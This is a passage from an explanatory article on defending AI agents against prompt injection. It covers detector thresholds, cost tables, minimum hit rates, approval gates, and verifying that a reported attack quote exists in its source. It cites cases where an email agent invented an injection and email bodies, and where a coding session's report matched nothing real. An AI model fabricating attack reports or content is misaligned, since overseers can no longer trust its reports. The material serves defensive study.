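The main objection to using the real attack rate is that attacks may be rare because defences are strict. If a developer relaxes the threshold, attackers may return, and last month's rate becomes a poor guide.

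The cost calculation can include this risk. For the detector with d' = 3 and misses 100 times as bad as false alarms, the best threshold is 2.27 at one attack in 1,000 and 1.50 at one in 100. The harm per million inputs, counted in false alarms, is as follows:

| Threshold | Attacks stay at 1 in 1,000 | Attacks rise to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | 35,000 | 243,000 |
| 1.50 | 73,000 | 133,000 |

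Choosing the stricter defence (1.50) costs 38,000 if attacks don't rise, while not choosing it costs 110,000 if they do. If the choice of threshold doesn't affect the chance of a rise, 1.50 is better whenever that chance is above about one in four. If relaxing the threshold attracts attackers, the case for 1.50 is stronger.

A developer can also fix a minimum hit rate and accept whatever false alarm rate results. For a hit rate of 90%, the detector with d' = 3 needs a threshold of 1.72 and flags 4.3% of harmless inputs. The threshold doesn't depend on how many attacks arrive, so attackers can't make it out of date by sending more. They can still lower the hit rate by disguising their attacks, so the developer has to keep measuring it on new attacks by people who know the defence. A more sensitive detector, with d' = 4, reaches the same hit rate while flagging only 0.3% of harmless inputs.

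A minimum hit rate also rules out a detector that looks good only because attacks are rare. Drummond and Holte argue in *Severe Class Imbalance* that a useful classifier must clearly outperform a trivial rule such as always choosing the more common class. In attack detection, that rule would never flag anything, so it would catch no attacks.

Developers can also reduce the harm from missed attacks. An agent that needs approval to send money or delete files does less harm when an injection succeeds, so its threshold can be higher. This protection works even if the agent doesn't recognise the attack.

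### Checking whether the reported text exists

As explained earlier, changing the threshold does little against invented attacks. A better safeguard is to check whether the reported text exists. Software can require each attack report to include an exact quotation and its source, then search that source for the quotation. A search like this found nothing in Huber's coding session.

The search must exclude anything the model wrote. The decoder returned the email agent's invented injection as tool output, so searching the tool outputs would have wrongly confirmed the attack. Searching the email on the server would have shown that the injection wasn't there.

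An attack may be real even if a search for the model's quote finds nothing. The model may have misquoted it, or the attacker may have hidden it in an encoding. Software can decode common formats before searching. If it still finds nothing, it can pass the original material to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the first report, because the report could prompt the copy to find an attack.

The search can't catch misread attacks, because the text in those cases is real. It also doesn't catch invented newsletters or receipts, because they raise no alarm. Preventing those requires fixing the gap in the input that the model fills. In the email agent's case, an explicit "body not loaded" error instead of a size of zero would have given the model less reason to invent a body.
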